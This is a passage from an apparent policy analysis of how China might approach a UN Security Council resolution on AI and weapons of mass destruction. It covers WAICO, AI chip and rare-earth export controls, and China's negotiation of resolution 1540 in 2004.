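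It is much less clear that the majority could impose anything important. None of WAICO's functions gives it the power to make binding AI rules for members. Magliveras speculates that it might one day issue legally binding principles and guidelines. Chinese officials have been advertising the opposite. Joining will not put unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report on WAICO's plans. Members do have some obligations, such as paying annual contributions and giving a year's notice to leave. They could also negotiate a separate AI safety treaty through WAICO, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

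Weapons are mostly outside WAICO's remit, because Article 3 limits it to civilian AI and so rules out work on military uses. As with the UN Panel, that wording might still allow work on criminal misuse of civilian products, and one of WAICO's purposes is to address AI risks collectively. But the three priorities Xinhua reports are capacity-building, practical cooperation between suppliers and users, and support for the UN. WAICO could not replace an AI counterpart to resolution 1540, though it might help poorer members carry one out by training officials or agreeing on test methods.

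The agreement comes into force after only three ratifications. After China ratified it, Russia's government also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian news service Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November. Magliveras worries that a body with three members would hardly count as an organisation, since two of them would make a quorum. The Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations, so the states that ratify first could also settle much of how WAICO works before the others join.

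### The texts China signed and declined

China has had to decide several times whether to join a text on AI safety or military AI that governments negotiated outside the UN. None of these texts is legally binding:

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Joined | Joined |
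| Ministerial statement on AI safety, Seoul, May 2024 | Stayed out | Joined |
| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Stayed out | Joined |
| Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris, February 2025 | Joined | Stayed out |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out |

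China's support extends beyond UN initiatives. It signed a declaration at the Bletchley summit, although British officials hosted the meeting and chose the guests. The declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models, and its signatories were especially concerned about risks in fields such as biotechnology. China and the United States made the same choice in four of the table's seven cases, so China does not simply do the reverse of what Washington does.

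China joined neither of the two 2024 Seoul texts that matter most for this subject, though it sent delegations to both summits. In the ministerial statement, 27 countries and the European Union listed among severe risks AI that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and they cited UN Security Council resolution 1540. The blueprint on military AI, which about 60 countries endorsed, stressed the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups.

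China may not have objected to those passages, since both documents covered other subjects that it could have disliked. The ministerial statement also dealt with risk thresholds and cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and the blueprint dealt with the conduct of armies and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In his 2025 statement, Sun named the military applications of AI as a subject for which the UN should be the main platform, which suggests another reason China declined the military texts.

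How specific a text is may explain China's decision to join or decline it better than the forum does. The texts China joined were general, while most of those it declined gave more detail on what governments or developers should do. Seven cases are too few to be sure, and the difference is one of degree. If this explanation is right, it is a bad sign for a resolution on AI and weapons of mass destruction, which would have to be more specific than any of these texts to be worth adopting. But China would have much more control over the wording in the Security Council than it had at a summit.

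China's absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence of its position on binding rules, because nearly every other government was absent too. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate".

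WAICO is the hardest part of China's record to reconcile with its stated preference for the UN. The 2023 Initiative supported discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI, but on 26 July 2025 China proposed an organisation of its own. It did so before seeing how two new UN bodies it supported, the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, would work. UN negotiators were still finishing the terms for both, which the General Assembly adopted a month later.

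China usually answers that WAICO complements the UN. WAICO's functions include convergence with the UN process, and Guterres called it a natural development of the 2023 Initiative. The answer has some merit, since WAICO can train people and run projects while the UN bodies discuss and report, and many other technical organisations also work outside the UN. But a sponsor told that AI rules belong in the UN can fairly ask why China set up WAICO outside it.

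### Inclusive rules or Chinese influence

On a charitable reading, China wants poorer countries to help write the rules. President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning developing countries, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described it as a step towards practising multilateralism. These are the government's own accounts of its motives, so they are less reliable than evidence from other states' actions. Many states co-sponsored the 2024 resolution on capacity-building, and dozens have joined WAICO, presumably because they expect to benefit. Developing countries also have grounds for complaint, because a few companies in two countries build most of the leading models.

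Others see WAICO as a bid for influence. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) links it to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. China's influence could grow without any binding rule. If officials from 30 countries learn to test AI with Chinese methods on Chinese models, their governments may well adopt Chinese standards because those are the ones they know.

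This is plausible, but most international organisations come about this way. The states that fund and host them expect something in return, and members can still benefit. A better test is whether China's partners would be free to choose other standards, which will be hard to judge until WAICO has been running for some time, though according to Xinhua's report, members may cooperate with third parties as they like.

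The American government has stayed away from global AI governance largely by its own choice, which weakens the sharper charge that China wants a forum without the United States. In the General Assembly, where it has the same vote as every other state, the United States voted against the members of the UN Panel. It could also apply to join WAICO, since Article 10 lets any state do so, subject to the Council's approval. Still, Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters are aiming at Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America, and are not much concerned with Western states, and China has certainly gained from the American absence.

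China's view of a Security Council resolution would depend on which of these motives was strongest. If it cared most about inclusion, it would dislike 15 states legislating for 193 and would prefer a treaty or a very broad consultation. If it mainly wanted influence, the Council should suit it well, since it has a veto there but only one vote among 38 in WAICO. If it wanted to work without the United States, the Council would be the worst venue, because the United States also has a veto there.

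Fu's speech in March 2026 seems to reflect both a concern for inclusion and an interest in keeping influence. He defended an existing Council resolution, over whose future China has a veto, and asked for new AI rules to come from a broader consensus. A draft written only by Western governments would make it easy for China to object that other countries were excluded, whatever its real motive. If Indonesia, Kenya or Brazil had helped write the draft, China would need a different objection and would have to raise it in front of its own partners in WAICO.

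## Peaceful use and the objection to export controls

China's main complaint about nonproliferation is that other governments use it to withhold civilian technology. China would have the same complaint about an AI counterpart to resolution 1540, because the chips and models that might help a terrorist are also used in hospitals and factories, and the United States already restricts their sale to China.

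In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office makes an argument with four steps:

1. Every state has a right to use science and technology for peaceful purposes.
2. A handful of countries deny that right selectively, through their own export controls and through groups of supplier states.
3. They say they are preventing proliferation, but their real aim is to hold others back.
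4. Nonproliferation rules should therefore be universal and non-discriminatory, and all states should negotiate them.

### The right to peaceful use

China bases this right on the three main WMD treaties. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy peacefully, and lets the parties take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention has similar wording for biology. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also promise in Article XI not to restrict trade in chemicals in ways that are incompatible with their obligations under the treaty.

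The treaties do grant a right to peaceful use, but it has conditions. They also forbid helping others to make the weapons, so a supplier that refuses a sale because it suspects a weapons programme is meeting its treaty obligations. The phrase "fullest possible" also leaves room for judgment, and these articles don't entitle a buyer to any particular machine.

The bigger problem for an argument about AI is that the articles cover nuclear energy, biology and chemistry but don't mention computers. China addressed this gap by sponsoring the UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), which recognises a right of "all States" to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes in general. But the resolution is only a recommendation and can't turn a right to nuclear cooperation into a right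 to buy processors. China can plausibly argue that a ban on selling vaccine equipment breaches Article X, but its claim to AI chips is only political.

The political objection to export controls has some merit. Fu (2024) told the Security Council, in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, that developing countries shut out of scientific progress can become weak links in global security. Those countries would also need computers to carry out any testing that an AI resolution required.

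### The supplier groups

The supplier groups are informal associations of exporting states. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and guidelines for selling them, and each member applies the lists through its own licensing law. The groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a new applicant.

| Group | Founded | What its lists cover | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear materials and equipment, and dual-use goods with nuclear applications | Member since 2004 |
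| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, pathogens and equipment useful for chemical or biological weapons | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and components that could deliver WMD | Outside; applied in 2004 without success |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers | Outside |

China is right that the export control groups are selective and that outsiders face lists they had no part in writing. But exporting a listed item usually requires a licence, which exporters can often get for civilian buyers. China's own control system also draws on the groups' experience, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025).

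In the white paper, the State Council Information Office says China maintains contacts with the three export control groups it doesn't belong to, and wants them to stay technical and keep their promises not to interfere with peaceful uses or normal trade. It doesn't ask members to close the groups.

China is a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has blocked India's bid to join since 2016 on the grounds that India hasn't joined the NPT. China says it applies the same standard to every country. That reason is defensible, but members of other export control groups can also give reasons for keeping China out.

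China's demand for non-discriminatory rules has a similar difficulty. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and requires all other parties to forgo nuclear weapons. China defends this treaty, although it violates the principle of non-discrimination if taken literally. China seems to mean only that exporters should not treat civilian buyers differently because of their governments' relations with Washington.

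### Nonproliferation as a pretext

In *Remarks by Director-General Mr. Sun Xiaobo at the High-level Segment*, Sun (2025) accused certain countries of stretching the concept of national security and manipulating the supplier groups to build a "technological iron curtain" in fields including semiconductors and AI. In his 2024 speech, Fu said such divisions would do more harm to international peace and security than the risks of the technology. Even allowing for rhetoric, that ranking matters to anyone seeking China's support for an AI resolution.

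Motives are hard to prove, and governments usually have more than one. Still, a security control looks more like a pretext if:

- it covers goods with mostly civilian uses
- it depends on the buyer's nationality more than on what the buyer plans to do
- the government that imposed it will trade it away for commercial concessions.

American chip controls do badly on all three counts, and so do some of China's own controls.

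### The General Assembly resolution

China first took its argument to the General Assembly in 2021, in a draft resolution. This was China's first arms-control proposal there in 30 years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021). The Assembly adopted the resolution that December and new versions in December 2022 and December 2024.

The 2024 version, which doesn't mention AI, has three operative paragraphs. In the first, the UN General Assembly urges states to promote cooperation on peaceful uses and not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", a phrase that closely follows Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the second, it encourages further dialogue, which might lead to guiding principles. The third puts the subject on the agenda for 2026. The complaint about export controls is in the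 preamble, where the Assembly notes with concern both "undue and increasing restrictions" and attempts to impose them through nonproliferation arrangements.

Chinese officials tend to describe the resolution as stronger than it is. Shen said in October 2025 that it urges countries to lift undue export controls. The Assembly only expressed concern about undue controls, and it urged states to drop only those restrictions that conflict with their existing obligations. A government that thinks its chip controls are lawful can therefore say it already complies.

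The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, voted on two paragraphs separately in November 2024 before voting on the whole draft. The results are in the UN General Assembly First Committee's report of the same title (2024):

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble paragraph on export restrictions | 87 | 53 | 22 |
| Operative paragraph on dialogue and guiding principles | 94 | 53 | 17 |
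| Whole draft | 102 | 53 | 25 |

The opponents included the United States, the United Kingdom, all 27 EU members, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Argentina and Türkiye. Most of the 53 belong to at least one supplier group, so they had an obvious reason not to let a UN majority decide which restrictions are "undue". Western governments generally argue that the groups help states meet their treaty obligations, and that exporters are more willing to sell sensitive goods when they trust the controls. The opponents also voted against the mild paragraph on dialogue, which suggests they were worried about a UN process that could rival the groups.

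Membership of a supplier group didn't determine how states voted, though. Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Belarus all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and voted for the draft. India, which belongs to the three supplier groups that China has not joined, voted against both paragraphs and then abstained on the whole text. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on the paragraph about export restrictions but supported the draft as a whole. Both host data centres that use American chips, which may explain why they abstained.

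In the white paper, the State Council Information Office says the Assembly adopted the 2022 and 2024 versions by an "overwhelming majority". In the 2024 committee vote, 102 of the 180 participating states (57 percent) voted in favor. Mexico, Chile and the Philippines were among those that abstained, so developing countries were not united.

China finds far more partners when it offers technology than when it asks them to criticise export controls. The draft resolution on international cooperation had 27 sponsors in 2021, including China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), and 35 in 2024. China's resolution on AI capacity-building, also in 2024, had more than 140, including the United States.

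China submitted the resolution again in 2026. The First Committee adopted it on 31 October and the full Assembly on 4 December, both Beijing time. In Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the committee vote, the foreign ministry describes carrying out the resolution as a priority of the Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's set of proposals on international security.

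This time the ministry presented the resolution, which is about nuclear, chemical and biological technology, as being about AI as well. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI and other new technologies were developing fast while the gap between rich and poor countries grew, and that the abuse of export controls was unpopular. He described the majority as large but gave no figures, according to Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026).

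The 2024 vote also shows roughly how the subject divides the Security Council. Of the 15 governments on the Council in late 2026, eight voted for the draft (China, Russia, Pakistan, Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia), six voted against it (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia), and Panama abstained. Five of the elected members leave at the end of the year, so the numbers will change. An AI resolution needs nine votes, and some protection for peaceful use might help win several besides China's.

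### Why AI chips make the dispute sharper

Supplier groups can control a product more easily when it has few civilian buyers. A company that orders equipment for separating uranium, for example, has to explain why it needs it. AI chips are much harder to control because almost any large company might want them, and the same processor can train a model for drug discovery, advertising or weapons design. Limiting a country's supply of chips slows its civilian economy, whatever the purpose of the limit.

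The American controls are aimed mainly at China rather than at terrorists. When the US Commerce Department introduced the main ones in October 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses.

Under the earlier controls, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Its new rule limits what American firms can sell to a data centre abroad if companies from China, Iran, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo use "significant volumes" of the centre's computing power, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*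 (2026), which cites CNN.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 19 November. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. The meeting was friendly, but large disputes over AI chips and export controls remain, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Trump administration is divided over chip sales, and its officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response to the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

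Much of China's complaint is valid. Most AI computing is civilian, and the November rule depends on where a customer is based. The US government has also treated some of these controls as negotiable. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That payment would presumably not reduce any danger from China having the chip.

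The word "pretext" fits less well, because American officials openly say they want to slow China's military use of AI, which is a security aim whether or not the controls are a sensible way to pursue it. That aim has little to do with keeping WMD from terrorists. A small group that wants help with a nerve agent doesn't need a data centre full of advanced chips if it can download an open model and run it on ordinary hardware. The sponsors of an AI resolution could therefore address much of the problem they care about without settling the chip dispute.

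### China's own export controls

China has a large export control system of its own, and the foreign ministry calls effective controls an important means of nonproliferation. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, and other goods, technologies and services related to national security and interests. Article 48 lets China retaliate against a country that abuses export controls to harm it.

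New Chinese regulations that came into force on 1 December 2024 replaced separate rules for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical dual-use goods with a single licensing system. The commerce ministry can put foreign buyers on a watch list if they don't cooperate with checks on how they use the goods. It can also apply the rules to some products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese materials or technology, a method the United States has long used with chips.

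By early December, the two countries' methods had become similar. On 2 December, the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on peaceful uses, and the United States tightened its chip controls. On 3 December, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons.

Rare earths raise the same issue on a larger scale. These metals go into the magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them. The commerce ministry gave national security and nonproliferation as its reasons. Carmakers in several countries ran short of magnets, and some stopped production lines.

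In October 2025 China announced broader rules that covered some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Exports for AI research with potential military uses would have needed case-by-case approval. China suspended the October rules for a year after Trump and Xi reached a truce, but kept the April licences. According to Ng, the two governments have extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.

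China defends its controls by saying that it licenses these exports rather than banning them, approves applications for civilian use and doesn't target any particular country. It adds, correctly, that licensing and end-user checks are normal international practice. China also points out that the United States acted first and that Chinese law allows it to respond.

Critics mostly object to the timing and scope of China's own controls. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the October rules a grab for power over global supply chains. China's controls show all the signs of a pretext that its own complaint suggests. Rare earths have mostly civilian uses, the December 2024 ban named one country, and China suspended the October rules as part of a trade deal. The April licences also weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, because they applied to buyers everywhere, including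 Indian carmakers.

China's own export controls show that it accepts such controls as a tool, including those based on nonproliferation, so long as it decides when to use them. This doesn't make American controls fair. China already has the licensing offices that an AI resolution might require. It also has reason to be careful about what it asks for, because a binding ban on "undue restrictions" could be used against its rare earth licences.

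### Wording that would alarm Beijing

The phrase "export controls" would not be fatal to a draft by itself. China voted in 2004 for resolution 1540, which requires them for WMD-related goods. In his 2024 speech Fu even supported bringing science and technology gradually into the Council's work. The trouble would come from terms that seemed to give American chip policy the Council's approval:

- *Chips or computing power as "related materials".* Every state would then have to control them, and Washington could present its own rules as compliance.
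- *"Relevant multilateral arrangements".* Resolution 1540 uses similar words, which take in the supplier groups. In an AI text they could also take in a future agreement on chips between the United States and its allies.
- *"Countries of concern".* A rule about terrorists has no need to classify states.
- *Duties to stop re-exports or remote access to computing.* These could oblige Singapore or Malaysia to enforce something very like the November rule.
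- *"Non-state actors" without a link to WMD.* A private Chinese company renting computing time abroad acts on its own account, so a loose definition could include it.

Resolution 1540 protects states' rights under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. An international text on AI could repeat this protection, but those treaties don't cover chips, so Beijing would want broader protection.

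China would probably most like to add the General Assembly's complaint about undue restrictions, which the United States has voted against and could veto in the Council. A more balanced paragraph in the same resolution says that measures against proliferation shouldn't hamper peaceful cooperation, and that states shouldn't abuse the right to peaceful use for proliferation. The First Committee held no separate vote on that paragraph, so it may have been less contentious, although 53 states rejected the whole resolution. American lawyers might worry that China would cite the words about hampering cooperation against the chip rules.

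A neutral saving clause has a better chance. It could read: "Nothing in this resolution requires or endorses restrictions on the supply of AI technology for peaceful purposes, or prejudges the lawfulness of any State's export controls." China could rely on the first half to show that the Council had not approved the chip controls, and the United States could rely on the second to show that it had not condemned them. The second half would also protect China's rare earth licences. The 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building is a modest precedent, since it called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment and still had American support.

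The clause would be credible only if the rest of the resolution matched it. If the operative paragraphs required states to restrict chips or check the nationality of data-centre customers, Chinese negotiators would have little reason to trust a statement that the Council had not endorsed such measures.

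## Sovereignty and China's handling of resolution 1540

China accepted export controls when it voted for resolution 1540 in 2004, but it rejected the word "interdict". Interdiction means stopping and searching ships or cargo suspected of carrying weapons or related materials, and Chinese diplomats did not want the Security Council to encourage other countries' navies to do it. That dispute is the best available evidence of how China bargains over a binding rule of this kind.

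Chinese officials usually describe sovereignty in much broader terms. In May 2026 Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said China opposes interference in other countries' internal affairs "under any pretext". Taken literally, this would rule out most nonproliferation rules, which tell governments what to prohibit at home. In this field the word covers at least four separate objections:

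- Outside enforcement: one state should not enforce its rules on another state's ships or companies.
- Intrusive inspection: foreigners should not enter a country's sites or see its secrets without its consent.
- Automatic punishment: a state that falls short of a Council rule should not face sanctions or force unless the Council takes a further decision.
- Lawmaking without consent: the Council's 15 members should not write laws for states that had no say.

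China complains most often about outside enforcement. In December 2025 it called the American seizure of a foreign oil tanker a serious violation of international law, according to Xinhua's *China says US arbitrary seizure of foreign vessels serious violation* (2025). In June 2026, when a reporter asked about a European plan to inspect and seize tankers suspected of carrying Russian oil, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China opposes unilateral sanctions that lack a basis in international law or the UN Security Council's authorisation. His answer leaves room for measures that the Council authorises, but China can veto those.

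### The dispute over "interdict"

In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of governments that cooperate to stop suspicious shipments at sea, in the air and on land. International law limited what the group could do on the high seas, where generally only the country whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over it. Another country's navy needs a special legal reason to board the ship.

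In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of pressure, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none.

On 23 September 2003, Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution that would have every state criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005), a history of the drafting, reports that a first draft went to the five permanent members in October and two more followed in mid-December. The early text also asked governments to help carry out efforts such as Bush's initiative, according to *U.S. Circulates Draft UN Resolution to Prevent Proliferation* in Arms Control Today.

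The December drafts called on states to cooperate "to prevent, and if necessary interdict," shipments that would contribute to proliferation. This clause was fairly mild, since "calls upon" creates no duty and the clause applied only as far as national and international law allowed. But on 19 December the drafters invoked Chapter VII, which sets out the Council's enforcement powers, in two paragraphs on domestic laws and controls. By January they had extended it to all the operative paragraphs, including the one on interdiction. A navy that boarded a ship could then have claimed some support from Chapter VII.

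Such a claim would have been plausible. Datan points out that the United States and the United Kingdom had recently treated an earlier resolution as sufficient authority to invade Iraq, although other Council members read it differently.

Rizvi (2004) reports in *U.S. Pushes Plan to Go After Suspected WMDs* that the talks had stalled by late February 2004, with both China and Russia refusing the draft. Wang Guangya, China's ambassador to the UN, called the issue sensitive and said the judgments of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, offered the best way to resolve it.

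The United States dropped the word "interdict" from the draft it submitted to the full Council on 24 March, which instead asked states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", in line with their own laws and international law. Datan writes that China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and did so only after the word had been removed. When reporters asked the American ambassador whether he had dropped it in exchange for China's agreement, he answered, "Well, look - any other questions?", according to the transcript in Negroponte's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004). The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows that Wang told the Council on 22 April that the drafters had removed the reference at China's request.

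China kept the Council from endorsing interdiction but did not obtain a ban on it. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* noted that the idea of interdiction survived in the vaguer phrase about cooperative action. Negroponte said that nothing in the draft stopped Bush's initiative from continuing, and an American diplomat praised the initiative in the Council just after the vote. China also stayed out of the initiative, and in September 2005 its chief arms control official still cited doubts about legality as the reason, according to UPI's *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (2005).

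### The open debate and the vote

More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at the debate on 22 April. Many of them raised concerns that China had hardly mentioned. Pakistan asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation to member states, and denied that the threat justified using Chapter VII. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and said the Council should not set norms on export controls. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted an exception because the danger was urgent. South Africa feared that controls on dual-use materials would extend to hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

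The sponsors made several concessions between March and the final vote. They gave states six months to report instead of 90 days, added references to disarmament, and made clear that no state would have to join a treaty. To satisfy Pakistan, they also specified that the resolution applied only to future events. A nuclear smuggling network headed by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had come to light earlier that year, and Arms Control Today concluded that Pakistan wanted to shield itself from punishment or pressure over the network.

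In the final text, the sponsors also obliged states to refrain from supporting non-state actors that sought WMD, whereas the March draft had only called on them to do so. China had agreed to the March wording, but it still voted for the stricter final text.

The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by 15 votes to none. China was the only permanent member that voted for the text without sponsoring it. Explaining China's vote, Wang welcomed the wide consultations and said the resolution complied with existing international law (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). He wanted states to carry it out by peaceful means and to settle their differences through dialogue. He also asked for protection of every country's right to use dual-use technology peacefully.

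| Objection | Who pressed it in 2004 | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcement | China, with Russia also resisting the early draft | The United States dropped "interdict" |
| Intrusive inspection | Pakistan, which refused any access to its nuclear sites | The resolution requires no inspections |
| Automatic punishment | Pakistan and many others | The sponsors said enforcement would need a new Council decision |
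| Lawmaking without consent | Pakistan, India, Algeria and South Africa | States kept control over the details of their laws, but the Council still set the duties |

Wang raised some of the other objections but did not press them. He asked for "peaceful means", a mild warning against the use of force. On 22 April he also said that nonproliferation rules should rest on universal participation and democratic decisions. But as a remedy he asked the sponsors to consult more states and accept their reasonable suggestions. He did not argue that the Council lacked the power to make such a rule.

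That argument would have been awkward for China, which had voted in 2001 for resolution 1373, imposing counter-terrorism duties on every state after the attacks of 11 September. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* calls resolution 1540 "another 'legislative' resolution". China may also have been content to let Pakistan, a close partner, make the argument, though the public record can't show whether it was.

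China shaped the text of resolution 1540 before voting for it in 2004. It had demanded a change to a clause that created no legal duty, which suggests that moving a contentious demand out of the binding paragraphs is not enough to win China's support.

### China's record since 2004

China sent the 1540 Committee its first report on 4 October 2004, a few weeks before the deadline. The Government of China's *Report of China on implementation of United Nations Security Council resolution 1540* (2004) lists, duty by duty, the Chinese laws that meet the resolution's requirements. China already required licences and end-user certificates for sensitive exports. Its "catch-all" principle also let officials control an unlisted item if it might contribute to a weapon. Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, could imprison people for life for making chemical or biological weapons.

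The report also says that China's border police had increased their sea patrols and tightened controls on ocean-going ships. China was willing to look for illicit cargo under its own authority and objected only to searches under someone else's. The report is China's description of its own system, and the Committee has no inspectors to check it.

The Council unanimously approved the Committee's main renewals in 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2022, so China voted for each one. The 2022 renewal runs for ten years.

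China has also held four training courses with the 1540 Committee for Asia-Pacific "points of contact", the officials whom governments appoint to coordinate their work on the resolution. They took place in Qingdao (2015), Xi'an (2017), Xiamen (2019) and Beijing (2024). According to the United Nations, officials from 27 states attended the Beijing course, which China and the European Union funded jointly.

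The courses also give China an audience for its complaints. In *Remarks by Director General FU Cong at the Opening Session*, Fu (2019), then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the officials in Xiamen that the supplier groups were "cartel-like" and discriminatory. He also accused the United States of using extraterritorial sanctions to force other countries to meet its demands.

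Addressing the Committee in late 2024, the Chinese diplomat Wu Jianjian called resolution 1540 an important pillar of nonproliferation and commended the Committee's experts (*Statement by Counselor Wu Jianjian at the Open Briefing*). He accepted that some export controls were necessary for international security, but said they must not come at the expense of peaceful uses.

The dispute over export controls then disrupted the Committee, whose members failed to agree on a programme of work for 2025. At a Council meeting that August, the United States partly blamed China, saying it had prevented consensus by promoting a false account of how nonproliferation controls affect trade. China's representative spoke a second time to reject the claim, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. The summary doesn't show who was right. The United States complained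 at greater length about Russia, which it said had kept the Committee's experts away from training events and conferences.

Members of the 1540 Committee agreed on a programme for 2026. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* welcomed this and said such consensus "cannot be taken for granted". The Committee has also published its first technical guide to national export controls, according to *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The guide is voluntary. The Committee works by consensus, so China presumably accepted the guide, or at least did not object.

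### Updating the rules for new technology

The Committee uses a standard template, called the matrix, to record what each state has done to implement the resolution. It last revised the matrix in 2017, well before chatbots could answer the public's questions about chemistry. At the August 2025 meeting, South Korea said the Committee should consider whether the template still suited changing technology. Algeria named AI as one of the developments that had increased the threat, but Russia objected to bringing "digital development and information security" into the Committee's work.

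China seems to stand between South Korea and Russia. Wu said that nonproliferation controls must keep up with the times and that developing countries should have a say in the criteria and lists. In March 2026 Fu went further and asked every country to strengthen its oversight of AI. Neither called for a change to the matrix or to the resolution itself. So far, China has said that national controls should adapt to new technology, but it has not asked the Council to impose new duties on governments to adapt them.

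In December 2025 the Committee agreed on the procedure for its 2027 review of the resolution, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). A government could use the review to propose adding a few questions about AI to the matrix. This would be a way to find out whether China wants the Committee involved at all, without obliging any country to regulate AI. But a single member's objection could stop the change, and Russia seems more likely to object than China.

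### The allegations against Chinese companies

The United States has long accused Chinese companies of selling missile parts and dual-use goods to weapons programmes. In 2014 American prosecutors charged the Chinese businessman Li Fangwei with using front companies to evade sanctions. American officials described him as a major supplier to Iran's missile programme. In 2023 and 2024 the State Department sanctioned several Chinese companies and a research institute in Beijing over supplies for Pakistan's ballistic missiles. In April 2025 the Treasury Department sanctioned companies in China over ingredients for Iranian missile fuel.

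China rejects sanctions that the Security Council hasn't authorised as illegal. It also says it enforces its own export controls. In his Xiamen speech, Fu said China had strictly fulfilled its international obligations for decades, and complained of "slanderous accusations" against other countries.

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. China could be right that Washington has no right to punish a Chinese company, even if the company did sell the goods. American sanctions are weaker evidence of a sale than a court's verdict, because Washington often publishes little of what it knows. Still, the accusations have continued under several presidents and concern similar goods, so it would be rash to dismiss them all.

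They also fit resolution 1540 imperfectly, since the alleged buyers were mostly working for states. The seller's status matters more than the buyer's. If a Chinese company exported missile parts without permission, it was acting outside the state's lawful authority, and the question is whether China met its duty to maintain effective export controls. If officials approved the sale, the company may not count as a non-state actor, and the complaint is about Chinese policy. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened.

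Violations of an AI resolution would be harder to prove. Investigators sometimes recover missile parts from wreckage and can trace them through serial numbers and shipping records. If a terrorist used a Chinese AI model that anyone can download, it might be impossible to show which copy he used or who supplied it. China would then have even less reason to accept another government's finding that a Chinese company was at fault.

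### How far 2004 is a guide

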